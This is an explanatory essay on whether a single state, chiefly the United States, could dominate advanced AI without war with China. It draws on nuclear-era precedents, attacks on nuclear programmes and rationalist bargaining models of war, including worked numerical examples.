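# Whether One State Could Dominate AI Worldwide Without Conflict

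## The claim and the terms it uses

AI dominance is a lead in advanced artificial intelligence so large and lasting that the state holding it can impose its terms on all others. No state has such a lead today. Some American strategists want one for the United States, alone or with its allies, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that the idea has gained ground in US politics. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a national programme to race to advanced AI, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Critics answer that other states, some of them with nuclear weapons, would not accept American dominance, so the United States would have to stop them from building advanced AI. If the critics are right, no state can have dominance without conflict.

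The dispute is mainly about the United States and China. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes the AI world as bipolar, with middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hoping to gain an advantage in some part of the supply chain.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and fix its software about as well as professionals do. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks. It might, for example, work out in a month a missile defence that human engineers had failed to build in forty years. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence,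 because AI that can do AI research could help build better AI, which would then do the research better still. Rendall and colleagues point to the work AI coding agents already do for AI developers as arguably an early sign of this loop.

People talk about domination because of what a state could do with superintelligence. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For example, a state would have this advantage if it could find and destroy every rival missile launcher and submarine on the same morning, and shoot down whatever the rival still managed to fire. Patell and Guest, in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), add duration to their definition, which requires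 that the state can get its way through every form of power and can keep that position indefinitely. They think it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, because the state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear.

A state could be very powerful and still fall short of this. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still works, from a "strategic monopoly", which upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the leader's mercy. A rival with a working deterrent can lose trade disputes and cyber skirmishes for years and remain independent, but under a strategic monopoly its survival depends on the leader's goodwill. From outside, a rival may not be able to tell which of the two is coming.

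### The argument in four steps

The case that dominance brings conflict runs as follows.

1. One state's dominance can last only if its rivals do not obtain comparable AI.
2. Rivals will not give up comparable AI willingly.
3. Stopping them therefore takes coercion.
4. Rivals can resist coercion, and will.

In this version the leader strikes first, against the laggards' programmes. Katzke and Futerman argue that a laggard might strike first instead. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, a nuclear-armed rival would rationally see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres and chip plants before the project was complete. The leader would be fighting to keep its lead and the laggard to avoid falling under the leader's power, so an argument that one war is unlikely does not automatically apply to the other.

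The leading state may not need to hold back its rivals. Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one. Suppose two states start almost level, and the one with more chips doubles the capability of its AI every four months while the other takes eight. After two years the first has doubled six times and the second three, so the gap is eightfold, even though neither has interfered with the other. However, the slower state could narrow the gap by copying. Katzke and Futerman expect gradual advances to spread across borders, and they add that rivals would notice a slow pull-away in time to respond. A lead that compounds peacefully would therefore have to grow very fast, or the leader would have to guard its technology closely, which already looks like a mild form of coercion.

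The belief that rivals will never yield rests on how high they think the stakes are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes states that treat AI as a winner-take-all contest, in which losing means "utter strategic subordination". A government with this view will not give up its place in the race whatever it is offered, but others might. A leader could offer them secure access to its AI and a share of the wealth, but they would have to trust it to honour the offer once it is far stronger. Trusting such a promise is the central difficulty in the bargaining model of war.

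Reassurance may not have to be perfect to keep a rival from attacking. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. The rival may also expect to catch up later. Each of these beliefs lowers the reassurance needed. It is also unclear how badly China wants superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing at all, since neither shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

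If the leader does use coercion, it may remain economic. Preventing a state from buying the best chips puts pressure on it without violence, and Forethought considers an extension of existing chip export controls by the United States and its allies the likeliest way for one bloc to pull ahead of the rest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which does not endorse a bid for world domination, lists among its open questions whether a project could win through propaganda and AI-driven persuasion instead of physical or cyber attack. This would be peaceful only in a narrow sense, since a population manipulated into surrender has hardly consented to it.

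Whether rivals would resist by force depends on what they know, which targets they can reach and what they fear. The terms used here come from nuclear strategy. A second strike is nuclear retaliation after absorbing a first attack. The standard example is a strike from a missile submarine that was at sea when the enemy destroyed every base at home. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. For example, a state might bomb a half-built data centre because the AI trained there might be able to disarm it in three years. A preemptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent, as when a state bombs an airfield because the planes there are fuelling for a raid tomorrow. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. Katzke and Futerman call attacks on unfinished AI projects "preemptive", but by these definitions they are preventive.

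Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive attack would come. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. Cyberattacks might not work. The two countries leading AI development both have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". Nuclear weapons give China the means to resist an American takeover, but also a strong reason not to attack American data centres. Rendall and colleagues do not treat this as settled, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

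Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions to their warning that racing carries a serious risk of great-power war: a state's rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, the state might be able to keep its project secret, or the rivals might think they could win. They consider secrecy close to impossible at the necessary scale. They dismiss the case of the unaware rival because, with nobody else racing, the leader would have no reason to race either. That reply works for a state that races out of fear, but less well for one that wants dominance for its own sake and might welcome a rival that was slow to notice.

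### Being ahead, outgrowing others and taking over their work

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three different achievements as one. The first, being ahead, means having better models and more chips than everyone else, even if they have good AI too. Katzke and Futerman describe this as the dominant aim in US politics, where the goal is a general technological advantage over China that need not include a race to superintelligence.

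If AI makes economic growth accelerate, a country or trading bloc that starts with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else and end up with almost all of it, without aggression or breaking any international norm. Forethought thinks this is possible for a bloc that makes a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The analysis deliberately leaves out whether other countries would intervene militarily, so it can show at most that a peaceful route is economically possible.

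Taking over AI development means stopping, controlling or absorbing other states' work on advanced AI. Unless those states agree to it, this is coercive, and the four-step argument is strongest against it. Evidence that China would fight a takeover does not show that it would fight over being second in AI, as it has been for years. Similarly, American companies' success in releasing better models is only weak evidence that the United States could make anyone else stop.

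### What counts as conflict, and how certain it has to be

"Conflict" covers at least four levels. The mildest is economic coercion, such as the US controls on selling advanced chips to China. Covert sabotage would include corrupting a rival's training run, the long computation that produces a model, so that the model fails and nobody can prove why. A limited strike might be a few missiles fired at one data centre. War is sustained fighting between armed forces, and its most extreme form is a nuclear exchange.

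The answer depends on which level of conflict counts. If economic coercion counts, the conflict began with the export controls, and dominance without conflict is already ruled out. If only war counts, a state might put economic pressure on its rivals and sabotage them for a decade and still claim to have dominated peacefully. The levels are also connected. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threatened states to consider sabotage or attacks on data centres, and they propose a deterrence regime based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Katzke and Futerman worry that the milder options make an attack more tempting, because a state may believe, perhaps wrongly, that a non-nuclear strike will not bring full-scale retaliation.

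Saying that dominance necessarily brings war is also different from saying that it probably does. One workable peaceful route is enough to refute the first claim, even if nobody ever takes it. The second is harder to refute and harder to establish. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. War would be far from certain, but a 41% chance of war with a nuclear power would deter most governments from seeking dominance.

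Conflict could occur even if a step in the argument fails. Patell and Guest argue that a state may take extreme preventive action because it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is technically possible. They report that the literature varies dramatically on how likely this is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme and a study by Burdette and colleagues at the low extreme.

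### The gap between the United States and China in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the best publicly available closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, which scored 368 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. The best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi 93 days behind, because an earlier Claude had reached the same score 93 days before. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.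 The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses Huawei's chip sales and satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

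These two gaps matter to different steps of the argument. A three-month gap is short enough for Beijing to think it can still win, which is one of the conditions under which Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to hold back from attacking. A fourteenfold difference between the largest sites could let a lead compound, particularly if progress comes to depend on how many AI researchers a country can run at once.

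## The American nuclear monopoly and attacks on nuclear programmes, 1945 to 2026

The United States once held a much larger lead than this in nuclear weapons. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other state had one until the Soviet Union's test in August 1949. In those four years the United States did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop its nuclear programme. This is the closest precedent for one state holding a decisive military technology alone. Since then, several states have attacked other states' nuclear programmes or planned to. These cases are some of the best evidence of how governments treat a rival's dangerous project before it is finished.

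### The Baruch Plan

Some American officials expected the monopoly to be short. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Bush and Conant feared that secrecy would start an arms race and recommended sharing the science and letting an international body carry out inspections.

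In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs under a plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, such as producing fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and only it could research atomic explosives. States could still run research reactors and do other harmless work under licence.

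Baruch expected this division to make inspection easier. Only the Authority would be allowed to run dangerous plants, so if inspectors found anyone else running one, that would be a violation whatever the plant was for. The Authority would also survey the world's uranium and thorium, and its staff would have free access to look for secret mines and factories.

The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing an atomic bomb, interfering with the Authority's work or seizing one of its plants. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He reasoned that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working.

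Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, reports that Gromyko wanted to consider enforcement measures only after the ban took effect. In December 1946 ten members of the Commission voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption.

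Moscow had good reason to dislike the order of the plan's steps. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the survey of Soviet resources came before the United States had to reveal anything comparable, so Washington could collect the information and then withdraw. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on with the game. Wallace also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided.

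A fairer sequence might not have been enough to secure an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Soviet cables show that in November 1946 Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, agreed to propose permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where they had a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe add that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had also lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. They think several causes would each have been enough to make the negotiations fail. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state.

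### Why the United States did not attack

The other way to keep the monopoly was to destroy the Soviet programme, or the Soviet Union. Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 and influenced American war planners. Leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued several times that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, even at the risk of war. He expected Moscow to give way. Unlike a plan for conquest, his proposal would have given the power to an international authority, but it also depended on the threat of war.

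The historian Marc Trachtenberg named his article *A "Wasting Asset"* after the American worry that the country's nuclear advantage would disappear with time. He found preventive-war thinking surprisingly common among officials and commentators until about 1954. The temptation to attack therefore outlasted the monopoly, which ended with the Soviet test in 1949. In one respect it grew, because the United States had far more bombs after the test than before it. In *Nuclear Monopoly*, the political scientist George Quester asks why the United States did not use its four years as the only nuclear power to impose a settlement.

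The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly partly because it had few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American stockpile at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. It was also unclear what the bombs would achieve. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The United States had shrunk its forces after the war and could not defend Western Europe, so the Soviet Union could have responded to an atomic attack by occupying it. Many officials also saw no urgency. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, described the comparison between Soviet and American industry as "oxcart-versus-automobile". The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, surprised most American military planners.

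The moral objection might also restrain a future AI leader. The other reasons for restraint depended on the weapons and armies of the 1940s and would not apply to a state that could disarm its rival with little loss.

The monopoly also brought less influence than American officials had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a hard line with Moscow, then turned to cooperation when he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, cites an analysis of more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change something, which found that states with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than states without them.

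### Strikes and near-strikes

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies sent commandos and bombers to attack a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway from 1942 because they believed Germany's bomb programme depended on it. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991.

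China is the case most like the AI rivalry, because a superpower was considering an attack on another large power. In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered stopping the Chinese bomb by force. According to Fuhrmann, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too serious, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Five years later, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities, even though China by then had nuclear weapons. Either strike might have started a war, but neither superpower attacked.

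In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, an Iraqi research reactor that France had supplied, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Iraq did not go to war in response, and France stopped helping its nuclear programme. How much time Israel gained is disputed. Iraq began a more determined secret effort after the raid, and was close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 war interrupted the work. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar in Syria before it had started operating. Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate, and few governments condemned the raid. President George W. Bush had refused Israel's request that the United States bomb the reactor. He thought the mission would be easy, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would bring "severe blowback".

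Israel spent years on covert action against Iran's nuclear programme. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* lists alleged Israeli cyberattacks, sabotage and killings of nuclear scientists from 2007 onwards. The best-known weapon was Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Estimates of how long it delayed the programme range from a few months to about two years. The attack did not lead to open war, perhaps because no government admitted to it. The delay was temporary, and by 2018 the main restraint on Iran was a diplomatic agreement. The United States left that agreement and reimposed sanctions, and Iran expanded its enrichment.

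On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. It destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. Iran has not let them back into any of the bombed sites, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts the uranium stockpile in question at 441 kg. The United States, Britain, France and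 Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

The bombing clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but without inspections nobody outside Iran can say by how much. Other governments also lost much of their knowledge of the programme. This time open fighting followed, with Iran firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the 12-day campaign. In November 2026 The Levant Files' *US–Iran War LIVE* (2026), a rolling news blog, described a confrontation around the Strait of Hormuz and an unconfirmed Iranian claim to have struck an American radar in Bahrain. The two countries had many other quarrels, so the 2025 strikes may not have caused the later fighting. The Soufan Center (2025) warns that American participation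 in the 2025 strikes may set a precedent for nuclear-armed states to justify preventive strikes on others.

### What makes an attack more likely

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They counted a state as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet member authorised one that never took place, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private. They then tested which features of the two states were associated with attacks.

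The clearest predictor was a history of violent conflict between the two states. Its estimated coefficient, which is not a probability, was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Chance alone would rarely produce an estimate nearly three times its standard error. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure. This rules out a calculation error but cannot show that the pattern holds in new cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that states are much more likely to consider attacking authoritarian governments than democracies.

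Fuhrmann and Kreps's most troubling result, in the 2009 version of their paper, is that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seems to deter attackers. States accept substantial consequences if they see a rival's bomb as a serious enough threat. However, the study covers attacks on states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the retaliation they could threaten was conventional. It is weak evidence about whether China or the United States would risk nuclear retaliation. The individual cases also fit the statistics badly, since Fuhrmann says that fear of the military consequences helped keep Washington from attacking China and North Korea. With so few attacks to study, the statistics could easily miss a real deterrent effect.

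Iran is a test case from outside the original data. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack less likely than the news coverage suggested. They noted that the only two peacetime strikes since 1941 were Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, both of which had fought wars against Israel, while Iran had not fought an open war with either Israel or the United States. Israel and Iran then exchanged direct fire in 2024, so the June 2025 attack is broadly consistent with their theory, even though they had thought an attack fairly unlikely. They also warned that bombing was unlikely to work, because Iran had spread out its facilities and might have hidden some. The missing plant at Isfahan supports part of that warning.

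In the 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective because bombs missed or planners did not know where the plants were. The successful strikes came long before the target was close to having a bomb, but early strikes are the hardest to justify because the threat may never materialise. Sobek, Foster and Robison studied military conflict more broadly and found that the risk rises while a nuclear programme is under way, when rivals have both a reason and the time to act.

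Fuhrmann answers the objection that these attacks have done little harm by arguing that near misses matter too. Attacks outside existing wars had been rare, and the Osiraq raid killed eleven people. But in the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if she had gone ahead.

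### How far the comparison with AI holds

The years from 1945 to 1949 show that a state can be far ahead in a decisive technology without going to war over it. They are weaker evidence that a state could dominate in peace, because the United States never dominated. It could not dictate terms to Moscow, and it kept the peace partly by letting its monopoly end. The Soviet response supports the claim that rivals will not willingly give up a comparable capability. Stalin did not attack the American programme, but he had almost no means to do so. As late as 1950, the Soviet Union could have reached the United States only with bombers on one-way flights or by smuggling bombs into American harbours. China today, by contrast, has nuclear missiles that can reach American cities.

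AI also advances faster than nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American bomb, whereas China's lag in AI is about three months. A strike that delayed a nuclear programme by a year could greatly benefit the attacker, and a year's delay would matter even more in AI if progress were very fast. But a rival only months behind might catch up before anyone decided to attack.

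AI is much more useful to civilians than nuclear technology was in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that private companies do most of the work on AI and that it already has great economic value. A government has reason to hesitate before bombing a data centre, because it might destroy services that millions of people use. But civilian use also makes it hard to reassure a rival that a data centre has no military purpose. Israel bombed Osiraq even though it was officially a civilian reactor under IAEA safeguards. A data centre that serves customers could switch to training a military system within hours, and satellites would not detect the change.

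AI is also easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A trained model is a file, and anyone who steals it can run it on suitable chips, whereas a state that stole a bomb design would still have to produce the uranium or plutonium. Information still helped the Soviet bomb programme. In August 1945 the US government published a semi-technical account of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in translation. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI had lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology. That is less true now of the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres, but a state that cannot afford such a data centre can still copy the trained model.

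AI also has no equivalent of the nuclear test. American leaders learned from the Soviet test of August 1949 that their monopoly had ended. A company could train a far more capable AI model and keep it private, and rivals might not find out for months. They might also believe that such a model existed when it did not. Strikes on nuclear programmes have worked best early, but a government hoping to strike an AI programme early would have to guess how advanced it was.

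Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a state has a secure second strike, more bombs add little to its security. A state that had fallen behind in bombs could therefore be safe with a few hundred that would survive an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A state that had fallen behind in AI might therefore not know how much capability it needed to be safe.

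## Why states fight over coming shifts in power: theories from 1978 to 2014

A state that cannot tell how much AI it needs to be safe has a reason to keep building data centres, and its rival then has a reason to build more too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Two governments that want only to be left alone can therefore end up in an arms race or even a war. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, describes the spiral model, in which each side's precautions alarm the other and intensify the competition.

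Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the dilemma is worse in some periods than in others, depending partly on whether attacking is easier than defending and partly on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A fixed fortress gun protects a border without threatening the neighbouring country, but a tank can attack or defend, so a neighbour who sees tanks arriving has to allow for an attack. The danger is greatest when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

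Offensive uses of AI are hard to distinguish from defensive or civilian ones, because the same chips can design a missile defence, plan a cyberattack or answer a bank's customers. It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that it will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons.

Jervis also compared the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. He expected more cooperation when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating. A race for a decisive strategic advantage is close to the opposite case, because a state that held back while its rival cheated might lose its independence, and the rival might gain control of everyone else.

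### Why states do not simply make a deal

The security dilemma explains rivalry better than it explains war. War is expensive and destructive, so two rational governments should prefer a settlement that gives each what it would expect to get from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made why they sometimes fight anyway the central puzzle for any theory of why wars happen.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each side 10. The stronger state therefore expects 50 from fighting (60% of 100, minus 10), and the weaker one expects 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a war would.

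If the stronger state's chance of winning rose to 90%, it would demand much more, but there would still be a division that both preferred to fighting. So a large imbalance of power does not by itself cause war. A state far ahead in AI could get very good terms from its rivals, who might do best to accept.

Fearon argues that several familiar accounts of war do not explain why the two sides fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting. One is that wars occur because no world government exists to prevent them. Another is that a state attacks when it expects to gain more than it loses. He gives two other reasons that do explain the failure to reach a deal.

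The first explanation is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and determination that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to mislead. A weak state may bluff to get better terms, while a strong one may have to hide its strength because revealing how it plans to win would help the enemy stop it. Quiet talks may therefore fail to reveal who would win, and states may have to run a real risk of war to be believed.

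AI could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that it was ahead. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military networks.

Better information can also make war more likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that they could not accept what would satisfy him, which raised the risk of war. Similarly, accurate intelligence about an American AI project might calm Beijing if the project were modest but alarm it if the project were close to success.

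Fearon's second explanation is the commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break the deal, and no court or police force can make that state keep its word. The other state can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal and fight.

One version of the problem comes from the advantage of striking first. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely trust the other. In his model, no settlement is stable if the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose either state would win 80% of the time by attacking first and 20% of the time if attacked, an advantage of 60 percentage points. If a war would cost each side 25% of the prize, their combined cost would be 50%,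 and under any settlement at least one of them would be tempted to attack.

Fearon doubts that the advantage is often so large. In July 1914 many European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks first-strike advantages more often worsen disputes that have other causes.

The other version explains preventive war between states whose relative power is changing. A rising state can promise to be generous once it is strong, but by then it will be able to demand more. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the Gulf's oil would have had great bargaining power over countries that relied on that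 oil.

This matters for AI because a promise never to attack would not alone remove the danger. A rival might accept that Washington had no plan to invade it and still expect to lose Taiwan, its export markets or its influence in Asia, one demand at a time.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each round, such as the trade and influence of a region. Each values the next round at 0.9 times the present one (its discount factor), so all the rounds together are worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The declining state has a 0.4 chance of winning a war now, but after this round its chance will fall to 0.05 and stay there. Fighting a war reduces its payoff by *c*.

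Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − *c*, or 4 − *c*, to the declining state. If it waits, it can get at most the entire prize this round, worth 1. From the next round on, the stronger state will leave it only what it could then expect from fighting, which is 0.05 × 10 − *c*, or 0.5 − *c*, and nothing if that is negative. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 plus 0.9 times the larger of 0 and 0.5 − *c*.

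| Cost of war, *c* | Value of fighting now | Most that peace offers if the later chance is 0.05 | Most that peace offers if the later chance is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.45 | 4.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 0.05, it does better by fighting whenever the losses from war are less than 3, or 30% of everything at stake. If its chance will drop only to 0.35, the rising state can always offer enough to make peace the better choice, however small the losses from war. The two cases differ only in the size of the coming shift, with the same prize, the same patience and the same lack of a world government.

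A smaller drop than a fall to 0.05 can also lead to a preventive attack. Fearon's general condition for such an attack is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor and p₁ and p₂ are the *rising* state's chances of winning now and later. With the numbers above, the declining state attacks if it expects its own chance to fall from 40% to below roughly one third. This condition applies only while the declining state's later share is above zero. Once that share reaches zero, the ceiling of 3 on the cost of war applies instead.

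Whether the states fight depends on the speed of the shift in power as well as its size. The rising state can give away the whole prize only until it becomes stronger, so a slower shift gives it more time to compensate its rival. Suppose that each round is much longer, so that the states value the next round at only half the present one. All the rounds together are then worth 2, and a 40% chance of winning them by fighting is worth at most 0.8. The declining state can get 1 by accepting the whole prize this round, so it will not fight even if it expects to be helpless afterwards.

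Powell generalised this result. He showed that bargaining can fail when power shifts by more, in a single round, than the amount the two sides save by not fighting. In symbols, the condition is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where B is the total value of the prize, M₁ is what the rising state could secure by fighting and M₂ is what the declining state could secure. The left side measures the shift and the right side measures the savings. Powell found the same mechanism at work in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups and in Fearon's account of prolonged civil wars, where one group expects to lose power and cannot trust the other's promises. A decline spread over many rounds may cause no war, even if the total loss of power is the same.

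The rising state's own losses in a later war also matter. In the table, the rising state takes everything it can once it is strong, so peace is worth only 1 to the declining state. Powell instead asks what the rising state could credibly promise its rival, which is anything beyond what it could win by fighting. If the rising state would lose 1 in a later war, it could expect 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 from fighting, so it could credibly promise up to 1.5. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 to the declining state, which is better than fighting when *c* is 2.

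A rising state that could win without suffering any losses could credibly promise only 0.5, so the same rival would fight. A state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage is in roughly this position. If it could disarm a rival safely, the rival would have one less reason to believe its promises. Patell and Guest add that foreign governments may doubt whether American intentions, even if benign today, would remain so once the United States had that much power.

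In the model, whether states fight depends on the size and speed of the shift in power and on how much they would lose in a war. For China and the United States, the losses are the most uncertain of these. In a nuclear war, each would lose far more than 30% of the value of what they are competing for, so an attack that was sure to lead to one would make no sense in this example. Sabotage or a strike on one data centre might seem to risk much smaller losses, and Katzke and Futerman worry that this would tempt governments to attack. The danger is greatest when a government believes both that its rival is about to become unbeatable and that it can prevent this without a major war.

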